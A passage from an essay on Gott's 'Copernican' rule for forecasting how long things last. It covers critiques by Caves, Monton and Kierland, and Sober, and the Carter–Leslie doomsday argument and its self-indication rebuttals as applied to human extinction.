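Gott's complaint about the selection is partly justified. Caves noted that the rule offered him good bets on both the youngest and the oldest dogs, and he deliberately chose the oldest. Someone who applied the rule to everything they came across at random would be right as often as Gott promises. But an opponent who knew the ages, and roughly how long such things last, could win steadily by choosing which bets to offer.

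The outcome shows that the rule is not universal, since it fails for animals with a familiar life span. It leaves open whether the rule works for someone who knows nothing about the life span, because both men knew roughly how long dogs live.

### How widely Gott meant the rule to apply

The dogs count against Gott only if he claimed that his rule was universal. Monton and Kierland, who find Caves's reading uncharitable, argue that a universal rule would be obviously wrong. If you know when a colleague's class ends, for example, you would be foolish to forecast its end from how long it has already run. They quote Gott's concession about radioactive decay and his remark in the *Nature* article that his forecast for intelligent life was arguably the best possible "short of having actual data" on other intelligent species. On their reading, evidence about how long similar things last always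 takes precedence over the rule.

Caves had seen that concession when he wrote his first paper, and said it left him confused about whether Gott considered the rule universal. He decided from Gott's later interviews with Ferris that Gott did. In 2008 he supported this by listing things to which Gott had applied the rule in print, including Christianity, the Third Reich, Canada, Manhattan, the New York Stock Exchange, General Motors, Microsoft and the internet. Gott had also applied it to himself. He was 46.3 years old when his article appeared, and predicted that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. By the same formula, he had a one-in-three chance of living past 139. Caves concludes that Gott's occasional cautions "don't cramp his style much". Monton and Kierland concede that Gott sometimes ignores his own restriction.

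Gott's own 2007 paper supports neither reading completely. In it he makes three forecasts of how much longer Bill Clinton would be president, as of 27 May 1993, when Clinton had been in office for 127 days:

- The rule gives between 3 and 4,953 more days, with 95 per cent confidence.
- The terms served by earlier presidents give between 72 and 4,295 days.
- The constitutional limits on a president's term, combined with past rates of re-election, death, resignation and removal, give between 226 and 2,796 days.

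Clinton left office 2,795 days later, inside all three intervals. Gott agrees that the forecasts based on more data may be more accurate. He thinks the rule is still valid when such data exist, only less precise. He compares it to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large square of sky. A sharper telescope may place the source within a smaller square without making the first result wrong.

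The comparison is fair for the success rates of the intervals, but the rule also gives a probability for every shorter or longer duration, and those probabilities can conflict with the data. Under the rule, Clinton had less than a 9 per cent chance of completing his first four-year term. Nobody who knew the Constitution and the history of the presidency could have accepted that figure, even though the 95 per cent interval turned out to be right.

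Caves overstates his case when he accuses Gott of rejecting scientific inquiry as irrelevant, since Gott prefers forecasts that use more data. But Monton and Kierland read Gott too generously, because he also applies the rule where such data exist and regards the results as sound. Their defence is more plausible for things on which no data exist, and Gott's main example is the human species.

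## What the critique means for forecasts of human extinction

### The forecast from the age of the species

Caves ends his 2000 paper by discussing the survival of humans, who Gott predicted would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He considers the temporal Copernican principle irrelevant to the question. By his formula, the chance that humans survive the next century is Q(200,100 years)/Q(200,000 years), which depends on the dangers of that century and not on how the observer came to be living in it. He writes that a species lasts if it can use its genetic variation and new mutations to adapt to changes in climate, geology and other species. Technology may change the environment faster than humans can adapt, or it may let them control the environment, alter their own genes or leave the Earth. Caves offers no forecast, but he thinks human survival probably depends on what people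 do now and in the future, and he urges them to think hard about it.

Gott's forecast, sometimes called a doomsday argument, gives a low risk of extinction over short periods. A century is 1/2,000 of the species' present age, so the rule gives a probability of about 0.05 per cent that humans die out in the next 100 years. Someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent would have to divide that estimate by 20 to agree with Gott. Monton and Kierland point out that the rule should also encourage anyone who sees almost no hope of intelligent life on Earth lasting a million years, since it gives a one-in-five chance of reaching that age. It is discouraging only for people who expect their descendants to spread through the galaxy, because it puts the chance of lasting another billion years at about one in 5,000.

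Olum thinks a sensible prior has two peaks, one for extinction or technological collapse fairly soon and one for a very long future after humans have settled the galaxy. The scale-free prior falls steadily as T rises, so it cannot represent this view. Olum also doubts that the species' age tells us much about either prospect. Humans took a long time to acquire the means to destroy themselves, but that has little bearing on what they will do with them.

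Gott's forecast also changes when it is based on births instead of years. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* recommends counting births because the population has grown, so a randomly chosen human is likely to have lived late in the species' history. About 60 billion people have been born so far, and the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will be. If the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year, and the rule gives a 75 per cent chance that the species ends within 1,200 years. On the same assumptions, the chance that it ends within the next century is 20 per cent, 400 times the chance from counting years.

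These forecasts start from incompatible premises. Sober notes in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* that, unless people are born at a constant rate, you cannot be both equally likely to live at any moment of human history and equally likely to occupy any place in the order of births.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

A better-known argument also uses births as its unit. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Unlike Gott's original argument, it includes a prior. You start with your probabilities for different total numbers of humans, based on what you know about nuclear war, asteroids and other threats. You then take your birth rank into account. If you treat yourself as a random member of the human race, a rank of about 60 billion is less surprising when the total is small, so you should raise your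 estimate of early extinction.

This step assumes that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers who actually exist, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. The shift is always towards an earlier end, though its size depends on the hypotheses you compare. As Monton and Kierland observe, Gott's rule can move people's forecasts in either direction because it replaces their prior with its own.

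Olum illustrates the argument with two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. At 150 million births a year, the smaller total would mean extinction in about 900 years and the larger one in about 1.3 million. Suppose you give the smaller total a prior probability of 10 per cent. The chance of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large, so your rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. The result is:

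P(smaller total | your rank) = (0.1 × 1,000)/(0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.99

A prior of one in a million would rise only to about one in a thousand. Leslie stresses that the argument raises your initial estimate of the risk but does not by itself predict that the end is near. He treats it as a reason to reduce the known dangers, for example through nuclear disarmament or a system to detect approaching meteors. Reducing those dangers would lower the prior and therefore the final probability.

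Olum replies that the calculation leaves out earlier evidence, the fact that you exist. A history with 200 trillion people gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion, so he multiplies each prior probability by the total number of observers before taking birth rank into account. This is the self-indication assumption, that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers.

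| Evidence you take into account | Odds, smaller total to larger | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither your existence nor your rank | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Your rank only (Carter–Leslie) | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |
| Your existence only | 1 to 9,000 | 0.01% |
| Both (Olum) | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The algebra is the same as in Caves's answer to Gott, with the total number of people, N, in place of T. Multiplying by N cancels the likelihood 1/N and leaves the prior unchanged, except for totals smaller than your rank, which are impossible.

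### Observers who could not have come too early

The justification for the extra factor is different, however. Caves's factor depends on the times at which someone might look and find nothing, as a visitor to Berlin in 1950 would have found no Wall. But no human can observe a time when there are no humans.

Caves's simpler derivation, which does not mention random observation times, does not remove this difficulty. It uses the probability that the species would reach the age of 200,000 years, which is 1 for every total duration longer than that. Leslie could accept this and reply that you also know you are one of the people alive at this stage rather than later. The dispute is over whether that fact is evidence about the total duration.

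In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says you can use Gott's method only if the period in which you could have observed a thing lengthens or shortens with the thing's lifespan. For the Berlin Wall, built in 1961, this would mean you were bound to see it by 1989 if it fell then, or by 2089 if it lasted until then. The Wall doesn't meet this condition, but the human species seems to, at least if only humans count as possible observers.

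Passing the test removes the factor T, but the forecast still needs a prior. Bostrom still rejects Gott's forecast for humans because it ignores the plentiful other information they have about their prospects. The objection that Caves shares with Buch therefore applies as fully to the human species as to the Berlin Wall, but Caves's second objection needs an additional premise.

Other civilisations could supply that premise. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines that you know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Ours is one of them, but you do not know which kind. Most observers belong to large civilisations, which suggests that yours is large. But you are also among its first 200 billion members, which is a thousand times less likely in a large civilisation, and this returns you to your original estimate.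 The reasoning requires no assumption about merely possible people, because all these observers exist. The case matches the population of things that last 10 or 100 years.

This works only if you know roughly what proportion of civilisations are large. If you only suspect that other civilisations exist, the doomsday argument gives you reason to think more of them are short-lived than you had supposed, and so to worry about your own.

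### For and against the self-indication assumption

Without such knowledge, the case for Olum's factor depends on how we should treat people who might have existed but don't. In a thought experiment Olum discusses, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start from even odds and conclude that the probability of heads is 99 per cent. Olum would start from a 99 per cent probability of tails, because far more people exist in that case, and would return to even odds after learning the room number.

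Olum describes two experiments to decide between these answers, both with volunteers in a large waiting pool. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks volunteers at random, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is then strong evidence of tails, and a low room number only cancels it. In the second, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, so being picked isn't evidence either way and a low number is strong evidence of heads. Olum thinks that being born is more like the random draw. The promise singles you out, since at most nine other people could have received the same one, and to apply it to the real world you would have to believe that you were bound to exist.

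Olum's other arguments concern what follows if you leave the factor out. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would cause great damage on Earth but not kill everyone. Humans plan to colonise space only if it explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, the Carter–Leslie calculation reduces the probability of the explosion from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The plan would have the same effect even if the star had already exploded and the light had not yet reached Earth. Olum finds this ridiculous and takes it as a reason to reject the calculation.

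The self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do an experiment to find out which is right, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Taken to the limit, the assumption would make you certain that the universe is infinite without doing any experiment. Bostrom also argues that you are not a random draw from possible people, because you could never have learned that you did not exist.

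Leslie's objection, as Olum reports it, concerns a theory that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose astronomers proposed this theory and then discovered that the Sun is at that distance. The discovery looks like impressive support, but on the self-indication assumption, a rival theory with planets everywhere would already have gained from its larger number of observers, and the discovery would only return the two theories to their original odds. Olum accepts this result. He says the discovery makes the first theory far more likely than it was just beforehand, when it was very unlikely because it implied so few observers.

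Olum is also prepared to side with the presumptuous philosopher, though he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage of having more observers. If long human futures received the same discount, it would cancel the factor of N there too and bring back the doomsday argument. Olum would therefore need a reason to discount large universes but not large human populations. He admits that the case against Carter and Leslie is less clear than the case against Gott.

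Bostrom mainly objects that the self-indication assumption favours worlds with more people even when people do not know their birth rank, in which case nothing cancels the effect. Monton tried to answer this by constructing a doomsday argument that works without a known rank. Bradley (2005) defends Bostrom in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, arguing that Monton's attempt fails. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument is unsound for other reasons, so he can reject the self-indication assumption without accepting that argument.

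### Sober's demand for data

Gott and Leslie both assume that your position in time is like a random draw. Sober objects that this is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Gott's version predicts that old species will generally outlast young ones. Against this, Sober cites data that the biologist Leigh Van Valen collected in 1973 to support the view that, within a given group of organisms, a genus or family is equally likely to die out whatever its age. Van Valen called this view the Red Queen hypothesis.

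Sober concedes that genera and families are not species. If the pattern does hold for species, they have a constant death rate, like that of an excited atom, and their age doesn't help predict how much longer they will last. In Caves's analysis, however, this undermines the forecast because it is evidence against the scale-free prior. It is not evidence against random observation, which is compatible with any death rate.

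Sober tests Leslie's version on two organisations he joined, the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association later. If two organisations are equally old and both still exist, Leslie's reasoning implies that the one Sober joined earlier will probably close first. Sober sees no such tendency. But someone can look for an organisation before it is founded or after it closes, so Caves's factor applies and also predicts no such tendency. The example therefore does not test the harder case, in which the observers are part of the thing they observe.

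He also objects that no physical process assigns birth dates at random. Bostrom replies that the self-sampling assumption describes degrees of belief and requires no "time-travelling stochastic stork". This answers the objection about mechanisms but leaves open whether those degrees of belief are reasonable.

When data are missing, Sober advises, "you should go out and get some". Monton and Kierland reply with their example of two geysers, one old and one new. A visitor who followed Sober and made no forecast would be no more surprised to see the old geyser stop than the new one. They do not call this irrational, but they think few people could maintain this attitude. They suggest on Sober's behalf that, for all the visitor knows, most of the geysers in the park are old and about to stop. They answer that this is only one of many possibilities, and that in most of the others it would be surprising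 to see the old geyser stop.

The geyser example makes it plausible that a completely ignorant visitor may use age as a guide. It gives weaker support for using age to forecast human extinction, because humans have fossil records of other species and some knowledge of the dangers they face.

Monton was at first a critic of Gott. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), he and Roush objected that Gott assumes without justification that the human race will not last forever, and that some versions of Gott's argument conflict with Bayesian updating. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's online record saying that he now thought the argument "mostly right" in the absence of other information. He and Kierland later showed that the version with the Jeffreys prior is consistent with Bayesian updating. Under Gott's rule, a thing aged 10 has a probability of ½ of reaching 20 and ¼ of reaching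 40. If it reaches 20, its probability of reaching 40 becomes ¼ divided by ½, or ½, which is also what the rule gives for a thing aged 20. Kierland and Monton leave open how the self-indication assumption would affect Gott's forecast for humans.

### A recent defence of the doomsday shift

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) keep the shift towards smaller total numbers of humans. They imagine a reasoner called Alice, defined by everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank, k. They then ask how likely it is that Alice exists and that a random draw from all humans would pick her. Brendon Brewer is probably the B. J. Brewer whose conversation with Caves helped prompt the 2008 paper.

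If the total, N, is at least k, one person has Alice's rank, and there is a tiny fixed probability, ε, that this person has all her other characteristics. The probability of drawing that person is 1/N. The likelihood is therefore ε/N for every total of at least k, and zero for smaller totals. There is no factor of N to cancel the 1/N, because Alice could have occupied only one place. Leaving her rank out of the definition would introduce one, but learning her rank would then add a second factor of 1/N and give the same result. Brewer and colleagues describe the effect as a mild reduction in the probability of very large totals. In Olum's example, it is a factor of 1,000, which is enough to raise a probability from 10 to 99 per cent.

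In 2006 the statistician Radford Neal rejected the factor 1/N in favor of a likelihood that only rules out totals smaller than k, as Caves's formula rules out durations shorter than the present age. One objection to the factor is that the last survivor of a worldwide catastrophe could use it, counting births backwards from her own, to conclude that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this inference, but add that a real survivor could hardly know she was the last, and would know enough about the past population for the factor to make little difference.

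They reject Neal's method because of what it implies about life elsewhere. In one of their examples, Alice knows only that she exists, and her prior for the fraction of suitable planets where life arises is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Neal's method makes her 99.9 per cent sure that this fraction is more than one in a thousand, which they regard as the presumptuous philosopher's mistake. Dividing by the number of observers avoids this conclusion, but the same division produces the doomsday shift when applied to human births.
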